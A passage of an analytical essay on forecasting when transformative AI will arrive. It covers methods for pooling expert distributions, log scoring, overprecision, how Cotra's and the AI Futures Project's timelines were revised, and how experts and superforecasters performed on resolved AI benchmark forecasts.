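Ten forecasts that agree provide little more evidence than one if nine of the forecasters copied the tenth. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead share a model, and Metaculus users can read those forecasts before entering their own. If eight out of ten forecasters take their dates from one model, a simple average of the ten gives that model a weight of 80%. Copying also reduces disagreement, so a reader who judges uncertainty by disagreement will end up with too narrow a distribution.

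Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to Ord's essay, tries to avoid adding to this problem, which he calls "deference cascades". He usually states probabilities close to what he would believe without deferring to anyone. Taking other experts into account makes his distribution a bit wider and his median later, but he thinks the difference is small. Doing so also raises his probability of a very early arrival.

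Experts can share a mistake even if they don't copy each other, and their disagreement doesn't measure the size of that mistake. Ord cites a graph in which the average Metaculus forecast for AGI fell from about 50 years away to about 5 within five years, and says that people on both sides of the debate have shortened their timelines. When nearly everyone moves in the same direction, the earlier gap between their forecasts was probably a poor measure of how wrong they could all be.

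Amodei and Erdil may also differ partly because they forecast different milestones. The 2023 comparison is better evidence because Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil all answered the same question. According to Ord's essay, Kokotajlo's forecast has since become later and Erdil's earlier, so at least some of their disagreement was temporary.

In the interview, Ord also separates forecasts of when AI could arrive from forecasts of when it will. Suppose two people both think there is a 70% chance that AGI will be technically feasible within ten years and, if it is, a 30% chance that a treaty will stop anyone building it in that time. If one reports the 70% chance that AGI could arrive and the other reports the 49% chance that it will, their forecasts differ even though they agree on both questions. Averaging the forecasts gives about 60%, which neither person believes is the answer to either question.

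Ord prefers forecasts of when AI will arrive. He is annoyed that people who forecast only when it could arrive can never be proved wrong, since they can always blame a pause. Wiblin pays more attention to when AI becomes technically feasible, because society has to decide by then whether to go ahead. Which forecast to use depends on the plan. A government considering a moratorium needs to know when AI would arrive without one. A researcher deciding whether to look for fundamentally new alignment methods, which is Ord's example, should count any extra years that a moratorium would provide.

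### Three ways to combine two forecasts

Once the forecasts describe the same event, a forecaster can pool them in several ways. The forecaster can average the experts' probabilities of arrival by each date, which produces a mixture. Another method is to average quantiles, which means averaging the experts' waiting times at each percentile. A third is to multiply densities, which means multiplying the heights of the experts' curves at each date and rescaling the result so that the total probability is 100%.

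The rules give very different results for the early and late experts. The last two columns matter most to someone deciding what to prepare for.

| Forecast | Median | 80% interval | Chance within 3 years | Chance of a wait over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early expert | 4 years | 1.4 to 11 years | 36% | 0.6% |
| Late expert | 20 years | 7.2 to 56 years | 0.9% | 31% |
| Averaging probabilities | 8.9 years | 2.0 to 39 years | 18% | 16% |
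| Averaging quantiles | 12 years | 4.3 to 33 years | 4% | 13% |
| Multiplying densities | 8.9 years | 4.3 to 18 years | 3% | 2% |

Averaging probabilities gives the widest distribution because it includes the disagreement as well as each expert's own uncertainty. For any mixture,

total variance = average variance of the forecasts + variance of their means

On a log scale of waiting times, each expert's distribution has a variance of 0.8², or 0.64. The two means lie 0.80 above and below their midpoint, which adds 0.65. About half of the combined variance comes from disagreement, and the standard deviation rises from 0.8 to 1.13.

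By the same rule, disagreement adds little width when the experts' medians are close together or their individual distributions are already wide. If the medians were 8 and 10 years, disagreement would account for only about 2% of the variance. If the medians were still 4 and 20 years but each expert had a spread of 1.5, pooling would raise the spread only to 1.7. Ord's advice therefore matters most to people whose own distributions are narrow.

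Averaging quantiles adds no relative width here, since the upper end of the interval is 7.8 times the lower end, as it is for each expert alone. The median of 12 years is later than the mixture's because the late expert's waits are five times as long and so count for more in an average taken in years. Averaging the logarithms of the waits instead gives a median of 8.9 years and an interval of 3.2 to 25 years.

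Multiplying the experts' densities makes the forecast narrower than either expert's, even though they disagree. The forecaster also has to choose a scale, because the scale changes the result. The table uses densities per doubling of the wait, whereas densities per year would give a median of 6.5 years. Choosing a scale amounts to choosing the prior that both experts started from, because multiplication counts that prior twice unless the forecaster divides by it once.

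### Which rule fits which disagreement?

Averaging experts' probabilities makes sense when they hold rival theories. One may think AI will soon automate its own research and set off very rapid progress, while another thinks it still lacks abilities nobody knows how to build. If either theory is right, transformative AI will probably arrive near the date that theory predicts, so a forecaster who can't tell which is right should keep substantial probability near both dates.

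Averaging quantiles is better when experts use the same model and data but make small, independent errors in choosing the model's inputs. For example, three colleagues might use the same formula but get slightly different dates because each makes a different guess about how much AI now speeds up programming. Averaging cancels some of their errors and keeps the uncertainty they all recognise.

Multiplying experts' distributions makes sense when the experts have separate evidence about the same quantity. If two surveyors measure a distance with different instruments, their combined estimate should be more precise than either alone. AI forecasters mostly look at the same benchmarks and trends, so multiplying their distributions would count that evidence several times. It would also let one confident expert nearly overrule everyone else. Amodei's near-certainty of arrival by 2030, for example,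 would remove most of the probability after that date, regardless of what Erdil thought.

Lasting disagreements about AI mostly come from rival theories, so Ord's suggestion of a mixture is reasonable. A mixture also works when an expert gives "never" more than 10% and so has no finite 90th percentile to average. A planner who averages the two experts' quantiles gets a 4% chance of arrival within three years and might ignore it, but one who averages their probabilities, as a mixture does, gets 18%.

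### Does averaging count the same doubt twice?

Experts may already have widened their distributions because other experts disagree with them. It seems that averaging those distributions would then count the disagreement again, but this isn't always so. Suppose the early and late experts each give the other's private view a weight of 25% before publishing. The average of their published forecasts is

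½ × (¾ early + ¼ late) + ½ × (¼ early + ¾ late) = ½ early + ½ late

This is exactly the average of their private views, so nothing has counted twice.

If only one of the two experts defers, the average of their published forecasts is skewed towards the other's view. Suppose the early expert gives the late expert's view equal weight with their own, and the late expert doesn't defer at all. The late expert's view then gets three-quarters of the weight in the average, and the median becomes 14.7 years instead of 8.9. This wouldn't happen if experts published their private views, as Greenblatt roughly does.

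A forecaster who averages published distributions and then widens the result because experts disagree counts that disagreement twice. Ord's two reasons can also overlap. Some experts may have broad distributions partly because they noticed the disagreement, in which case their breadth is not separate evidence for his conclusion. A mixture of their forecasts would still be broad, but counting the two reasons as independent would be a mistake.

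### What a broad distribution means for plans

Ord warns policy makers against treating uncertainty as permission to choose whichever date they like. He also thinks they can't wait for the uncertainty to clear, because it probably won't until AI is already changing the world. In the interview he compares them to a town near a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon. It should also start building earthworks to divert the lava, though these wouldn't be finished in time for an eruption within a year.

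He recommends that governments, civil society and academics hedge more against an early arrival, since that is when the world would be least prepared. But he suspects that people who already work on AI safety may have started betting on an early arrival instead of just hedging against it. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, the US could have a president nobody expects today, other companies could lead the field, and China could have a much stronger chip industry. Plans that depend closely on today's companies and politicians would be less useful.

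Ord especially defends projects that take five years or more. He allows about five years for a book to have a real effect, from planning it to people reading it, and gives a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI comes first. The book therefore keeps 80% of the value he would otherwise expect. Some slow projects also grow very large. Giving What We Can, the charity-pledge organisation he co-founded in 2009, now has more than 10,000 members, and AI governance grew from an idea into an academic field in about ten years.

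This calculation treats a project as worthless if AI arrives first and fully valuable if it doesn't. If the chance of being too late is q, a slow project is the better choice only if it would be worth more than 1/(1 − q) times as much as a quick one. That threshold is 1.25 at Ord's 20% and only 2 at 50%, so a slow project with ten times the impact is easily worth doing in both cases. In practice the threshold is somewhat higher, because a project that finishes shortly before AI arrives has little time to do any good.

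### The case for short-term work

Greenblatt accepts that distributions should be broad and that people should plan for the whole range, but still thinks most people should focus on early arrival. He gives roughly a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and 50% within five. These figures aren't directly comparable with Ord's 20%, since AI could automate its own research some time before it transforms the world. But Greenblatt's main argument is about leverage, meaning how much good a piece of work does if AI arrives when that work assumes it will.

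He thinks leverage is higher if AI arrives soon, because fewer people are preparing for that case, the danger is greater, and plans are easier to target when less will have changed. He also expects people to think more clearly about the near future. He believes work for an early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes later, more so than work for a late arrival does if AI comes early.

Suppose one project helps only if AI arrives within five years and another only if it arrives later. At Ord's 20% chance of arrival within five years, the first project needs more than four times the leverage of the second to be better. At 50%, it needs only slightly more leverage than the second. If the first project would also keep half of the second's value when AI arrives late, as Greenblatt's point about transfer suggests it might, then at 20% it needs only more than twice the leverage. Two people with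 the same distribution could therefore choose different projects if they disagree about leverage.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note from two months before Ord's essay, disputes that early arrival has the advantage. It accepts that the early case is more neglected and carries a higher risk of AI takeover, but argues that these points leave out major considerations on the other side. Greenblatt is most sympathetic to the objection that work on making a future that avoids disaster as good as possible may have more leverage if AI arrives late. He doesn't currently believe that it does, or that such work should be a large share of the total, but he is very unsure about both.

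Nobody has measured leverage, so neither side can settle the general question with numbers. Ord and Greenblatt also disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Ord guesses that about half of the plans that would produce results in the 2030s should be replaced by quicker ones once people allow for AI arriving first. He objects to advice that everybody should work only on things that produce results within a year, although Wiblin says he hasn't heard anyone go that far. An established AI safety researcher may well have a useful project that short. Someone in another profession might need the whole year to retrain for AI policy, and Ord thinks the move could still be worthwhile.

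## Have past distributions been too narrow or centred too late?

Transformative AI hasn't arrived, so nobody can fully score a distribution over its arrival date yet. But forecasters have also predicted benchmark results, company revenue and mathematical breakthroughs, and the dates for many of those predictions have passed. Forecasters have revised their median arrival dates several times since 2020. These records give some evidence of whether the arrival distributions were too narrow or centred too late.

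### What the log score rewards

The log score of an arrival forecast is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the year in which the milestone arrived:

score = log₂ p(arrival year)

Each doubling of that probability adds one bit to the score. Forecasters like this rule because they can't raise their expected score by stating probabilities they don't believe.

The two log-normal forecasts compared earlier both have a median wait of 5 years, with a log-scale spread of 0.5 for the narrow one and 1.5 for the wide one.

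| Arrival after | Wide forecast's score minus narrow forecast's |
|---|---|
| 1 year | +5.1 bits |
| 5 years | −1.6 bits |
| 11 years | 0 |
| 20 years | +3.3 bits |
| 40 years | +9.5 bits |

The wide forecast can score at most 1.6 bits worse than the narrow one. This happens if AI arrives at the shared median, where the wide forecast's probability density is a third as high. There is no limit to how much worse the narrow forecast can score. If AI arrives after 40 years, for example, the wide forecast will have given that date about 700 times as much probability as the narrow one.

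The narrow forecast still scores better if arrival comes between about 2.3 and 11 years from now, and someone who believes it gives that an 88% chance. On average, the wide forecast scores 0.9 bits worse if the narrow one is correct, while the narrow forecast scores 4.2 bits worse if the wide one is correct. A forecaster should therefore choose the wide one unless they are more than 82% sure of the narrow one.

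An even mixture of the two forecasts is safer still. It gives every date at least half the probability that either forecast gives it, so its log score can't be more than one bit worse than the better forecast's.

Readers can also score a forecast before the milestone arrives, using the probability it gave to no arrival so far. Under a logarithmic score, someone who gave a 25% chance of arrival by now has lost 0.4 bits, while someone who gave 1% has lost almost nothing. This difference is small, so each year without AGI gives little evidence about who forecasts well.

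### Are people's intervals too narrow?

Psychologists use "overprecision" to mean too much confidence in the accuracy of one's estimates. An overprecise person's 90% intervals contain the truth much less than 90% of the time. Most of the thesis students described earlier were overprecise, since fewer than half finished by their own worst-case date.

In *AI forecasting retrospective* (2025), the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini found strong signs of overprecision about AI before he knew any of the answers. He had asked visitors to his website for 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030, each with a 90% interval. One question concerned the share of human entrants that the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. Although an answer of "0 to 100%" was certain to be right, people gave such narrow and scattered ranges that no possible result falls inside more than half of them.

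At least half of the intervals will therefore miss the true answer, whatever happens with AI. Carlini reports the same overconfidence on every question, both among people who expect AGI soon and among people who think AI is a fad. His respondents were volunteers who may not have spent long on their answers, so professional forecasters could do better.

The correction for overprecision can be large. If someone's 90% intervals contain the truth only half the time, and their errors follow a bell curve on a log scale, they should multiply their log-scale spread by 2.4. This would widen the narrow forecast's 80% interval from 2.6 to 9.5 years to about 1 to 24 years, with the same median. Lifland and Halstead, whose upper bounds on the wait are more than 50 times their lower bounds, need this correction less than Amodei, who was almost certain of an arrival by 2030.

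### How a forecast should move while nothing arrives

Overprecision doesn't show whether a forecast is centred too early or too late. Changes in the median over time can give a clue, but only after allowing for the changes expected in any sound forecast.

A log-normal forecast with a 25th percentile of 4 years and a median of 8 puts 25% of its probability on the first four years. If those years pass without arrival, the forecaster removes that 25% and scales up the other 75%. The new median is about year 11, where the old cumulative curve reached 62.5%, halfway between 25% and 100%. Other curves through the same two points give similar new medians, from year 10.5 for a Weibull to year 12 for a Fréchet.

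The table continues the calculation and compares it with a narrower log-normal that has the same starting median and a spread of 0.5.

| Years without arrival | Wider forecast: median | Remaining wait | Narrower forecast: median | Remaining wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Year 8 | 8 years | Year 8 | 8 years |
| 4 | Year 11 | 7 years | Year 8.4 | 4.4 years |
| 8 | Year 16 | 8 years | Year 11 | 3.2 years |
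| 12 | Year 21 | 9 years | Year 15 | 3 years |

Someone with the wider distribution should keep saying AGI is "about eight years" away for more than a decade if it hasn't arrived and nothing else changes their mind, even though people often laugh at forecasters who keep giving the same number of years.

In practice forecasters also see news about AI, but they can't consistently expect it to move their probability for a fixed date up or down on average. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2036 and thinks next year's news is equally likely to be good or bad. If good news would raise the figure to 60%, bad news has to lower it to 20% to keep the average at 40%. Someone who expects to be at 60% next year whatever happens should say 60% now.

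This rule applies to the probability of arrival by a fixed date. The median date can drift later without breaking it, as happens under Gott's rule. A long run of shifts to earlier dates is harder to justify, because the passage of time alone pushes the median later.

The same rule limits how often large revisions should happen. If a forecaster gives an event probability p of happening by some date, the chance that their probability ever rises to q before then can't be more than p/q. Someone who gives AGI by 2036 a 10% chance should therefore see at most a one-in-five chance of ever reaching 50%. If they think the chance is higher, their 10% is already too low. A rise of that size suggests that the original centre was too late, but it could also happen to up to one in five sound forecasters.

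### What the moving medians show

Metaculus users have moved their median date for AGI about four decades earlier. In 2020 it was about 50 years away, according to 80,000 Hours, and within about four years it had moved to 2031, five or six years away.

How much this counts against the 2020 forecast depends on the forecast's width. A log-normal with a median of 50 years and a spread of 1.5 gives a 16% chance of AGI by 2031. The chance of that figure later rising to 50% is at most 31%, so such a revision would not count heavily against the forecast. With a spread of 0.8, the original chance is only 3%, and the chance of it rising to 50% is at most 6%. The group of forecasters also changed as the question attracted more people, so the fall doesn't show that the same forecasters changed their minds.

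The Metaculus forecast has since moved later. By February 2026, 80,000 Hours found that the 25% date had gone from 2027 to 2029 in about a year, and the median from 2031 to 2033. Most of this shift could come from a year passing without arrival, rather than from disappointing AI progress. If a log-normal forecast has a 25th percentile of two years and a median of six, one year without arrival moves the median date almost two years later and the 25th percentile date more than one year later.

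AI researchers' forecasts also moved earlier. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for machines being able to do every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, and the median date for every occupation moved 48 years earlier, to 2116. Sarma and colleagues think the signal is stronger because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all moved in the same direction. This holds only to the extent that the methods are independent, and the release of ChatGPT probably influenced all of them.

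#### Cotra's missing decade

Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report had a median of around 2050, and by 2022 she had moved her own median to 2040. In February 2026, Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on Astral Codex Ten, examined where the report went wrong. Alexander thinks most of her premises have held up very well. She expected computing power to drive progress, and she came close on how quickly companies would increase spending and chips would get cheaper.

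Cotra's large error was to assume that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year. Epoch AI later estimated the improvement at 200% a year. Cotra had relied mainly on the OpenAI study of image recognition that Davidson also used, which implies an improvement of about 70% a year. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't optimise directly for something nobody has built. Later research found that progress is up to ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and the image test was easy. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model.

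Epoch's figures for computing power and algorithms together imply that effective computation grows 10.7-fold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in Cotra's report. Tenfold growth then takes just under one year instead of about two and a half. If that pace lasted, effective computation would grow through the 17 orders of magnitude between her lowest and highest anchors in about 17 years instead of 43. Correcting this one input moves the centre earlier and makes the distribution much narrower.

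One reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten suggests instead that social pressure may have fixed Cotra's conclusion in advance, and that if her figure for algorithms had been higher, she would have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable. The reader notes that she attributed her move to 2040 mostly to further thought and discussion, not to events. Alexander replies that hers was the only relevant study available at the time, which left little room for adjustment. The reader answers that she had room elsewhere, since her revision changed about five other parts of the model.

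No outsider can settle this, and the reader admits the theory is hard to disprove. But a forecaster whose median can move ten years through reflection alone should have a distribution wide enough to allow for that. Cotra's model gave a fairly wide one, with a 10% chance that training transformative AI would be affordable by 2032 and a 78% chance by 2100.

#### How many bits did anyone win?

One of Cotra's friends objected that people who expected AGI much sooner than she did gain only a little, measured in bits, from the revision they sometimes treat as a decisive victory. Cotra gave about 15% to AGI before 2036, of which perhaps 10 percentage points fell after 2025. Someone with much earlier views might have given 40% to the years from 2026 to 2035. That forecaster would beat Cotra by log₂(40 ÷ 10), or 2 bits, if AGI arrives in those years, and lose to her by about 0.6 bits if it doesn't.

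A two-bit advantage multiplies the odds in favour of the early forecaster by four. But that is much less than the gap between the medians suggests, and nobody has gained it yet. Some people with early views also put a lot of probability on years that have now passed, which reduces any gain. Yudkowsky's score can't be calculated because he hasn't published his percentiles.

Another participant in this argument compared Cotra's 2020 model, which gave about 5% by 2028 and 10% by 2031 or 2032, with her later forecast of 25% and 50% for the same years. Her probabilities had risen roughly fivefold. The later forecast was for a weaker milestone, while the model estimated when training would become affordable, which comes before anyone does it. These differences partly offset each other. A consistent forecaster should see a probability rise fivefold at most one time in five, so the rise is evidence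 against the original centre but doesn't prove much about Cotra's method.

#### Later, then earlier

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts in both directions. Newspapers reported in January 2026 that it had pushed its dates later, but in April Kokotajlo and colleagues moved them earlier. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. By August, their medians were November 2027 and January 2030, respectively.

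Some of the April change came from measurements and some from judgement. New AI models had continued the fast trend in METR's time horizons, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. At four months per doubling, this alone brings the date forward by about six months. The forecasters also gave a little weight to AI company researchers who had stood by their early predictions.

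These swings are compatible with sound forecasting, even though they look erratic side by side. In January, Kokotajlo gave about a 50% chance of an Automated Coder by late 2029. In August, his 90th percentile was April 2030, so he now gives nearly a 90% chance by late 2029. A consistent forecaster's probability can rise from 50% to 90% more than half the time. The larger risk is that readers notice only the changes in one direction. In April 2026, the same month the group moved its dates earlier, Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), written for business readers, reported that the group had pushed AGI back to between 2029 and 2032.

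### Forecasts that have resolved

Resolved forecasts are better evidence than shifts in median forecasts because they can be checked against what happened. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and experts about threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the results for the first 38 questions to resolve. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the AI results that occurred, and the experts' advantage in log score calculated from those probabilities.

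| AI result | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% | 1.2 bits |
| Score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25% | 1.8 bits |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% | 1.1 bits |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 1.9 bits |

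Both the experts and the superforecasters expected slower progress than occurred. The experts scored six bits better than the superforecasters over these four questions, but the questions aren't independent, because one surprise about language models would affect them all. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Both groups were too optimistic about clean hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so the error wasn't general pessimism about technology. Their median forecasts for carbon removal in 2024 were 32 to 60 times the actual amount. Individual forecasters also did no better than a formula that extended the current trend, though many of the questions suited that formula because little changed.

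AI experts have continued to underestimate the pace of progress since then. In late 2025 the institute's standing panel forecast the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

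A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had solved three between them, so the advance was smaller than it looks. But the earlier models' combined score of 20% was already above the experts' forecast for the following year.

#### Did everyone underestimate AI?

A different group did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses predictions for the end of 2025 by 421 people, most of whom were recruited through a newsletter and social media posts about AI. Half of them expected machines that outperform people at every task by 2030.

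| Question | Value at the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
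| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The medians were close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one, which doesn't suggest a strong bias about benchmarks in either direction. The group underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the starting figure for OpenAI was several months old. It also overestimated public concern.

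Benjamin Todd found a clearer bias in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), where he compared forecasts by several groups and himself with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public predicted the slowest progress, followed by AI experts, while AI company leaders predicted slightly faster progress than occurred. In August 2025, Todd had forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

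He gives two reasons for his mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also thought about benchmark scores in percentage points. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, so low scores can rise faster than people expect. His forecasts were more accurate after he corrected both mistakes.

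The outcomes fell inside Todd's intervals for three of his five formal forecasts, and the other two forecasts were too slow. He doesn't say what probability the intervals were meant to cover. If they were 80% intervals, a calibrated forecaster would miss at least two out of five about a quarter of the time. His record is therefore little evidence about his calibration, although the direction of both misses fits the experts' results.

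The largest surprise was in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median date by which AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026, but mathematicians may need several years to confirm the result. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%, so his forecast would receive a penalty of 3.8 bits if the proof is correct.

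Researchers haven't always underestimated AI progress. In 2016, 352 of them forecast 32 AI milestones, and six years later Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their overall view of progress "just right". But researchers surveyed in 2022 thought AI wouldn't write simple Python code until about 2027, whereas 80,000 Hours says it could perhaps do so by 2023. An older Open Philanthropy analysis found that people in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes had underestimated progress on benchmarks. Forecasters have often underestimated progress, but by how much depends on the group and the period.

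#### Forecasts that were too fast

AI has progressed more slowly than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Its authors estimated in February 2026 that progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the estimate to 70–90%. An event that the scenario places two years after publication would take about three years at 65% of the scenario's pace and 2.2 to 2.9 years at 70–90%.

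These grades are the team's own, and they measure the scenario against the team's most likely year, which was earlier than their medians. A pace of 70–90% is therefore a smaller error for their full distributions than it seems. Revenue has grown faster than in the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion according to Todd.

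Company leaders have more often expected progress too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists failed predictions for 2025 by three of them. Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code, Elon Musk expected an AI smarter than any human, and Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce. The anonymous site picks the loudest predictions, which are probably less accurate than average, and had graded only five when it published these results. Todd is less critical, and thinks anyone who heard a company leader promise something in six months, and allowed six to 18 months instead, would have done well.

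A delay of up to a factor of three adds more time to distant predictions. If it applied to a claim that AGI is three years away, AGI would arrive in three to nine years. But nobody knows whether it applies to predictions that long, since the leaders' resolved predictions cover only short periods.

### From benchmarks to arrival dates

People who underestimated benchmark progress should clearly expect higher scores next time. Whether they should also bring forward their date for transformative AI depends on why that date was late. If it was late because they expected slow progress on benchmarks, they were wrong about something their forecast relied on. But fast progress doesn't contradict the forecast of someone who expected it and chose a late date because they doubted that benchmarks measure what matters. Epoch AI cites Lifland and Erdil as an example of this disagreement.

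In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected them later. The second group's predictions were slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance, so that year's results gave almost no reason to trust either group's arrival dates more.

The Forecasting Research Institute looked for a similar link in its 2022 tournament and found none. Forecasters with better short-term accuracy held no consistent view about the risk of human extinction or other catastrophes by 2100. Those questions differ from the arrival date of AI but depend on it, so the result is a reason not to treat a good year of forecasts as evidence that someone can predict the distant future.

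The economic record is mixed. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania accepts that people who predicted rapid progress were right, which makes the lack of economic growth and job losses more puzzling to him. Todd expected most of the economy to carry on as normal at this stage, so the absence of upheaval matches his forecast. Revenue is the main evidence that economic effects have come early, because customers have paid for AI much sooner than even enthusiastic forecasters expected.

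The most direct challenge to benchmark-based dates is *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam. Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google have released about AI's work inside their own companies. AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusts the OpenAI figure for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Benchmark-based estimates of this task length are 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's.

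Part of the gap comes from how people measure task length. METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who already knows the code may be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

A gap that stays the same size has a modest effect on the arrival date. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at four months per doubling. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-world figure grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend from June to October 2026. Slower growth has a larger effect because it lengthens every remaining doubling. If AI still needs ten doublings, the wait is 3.3 years at four months each and 6.7 years at eight.

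Five months of data from one company can't establish a growth rate, and Naam had to adjust the figures before comparing them. The figures are still more relevant to the Automated Coder than a test score is, because they record what AI does for the engineers it would have to replace. A forecaster who has moved their dates earlier because of benchmarks should check whether this measure starts to catch up.
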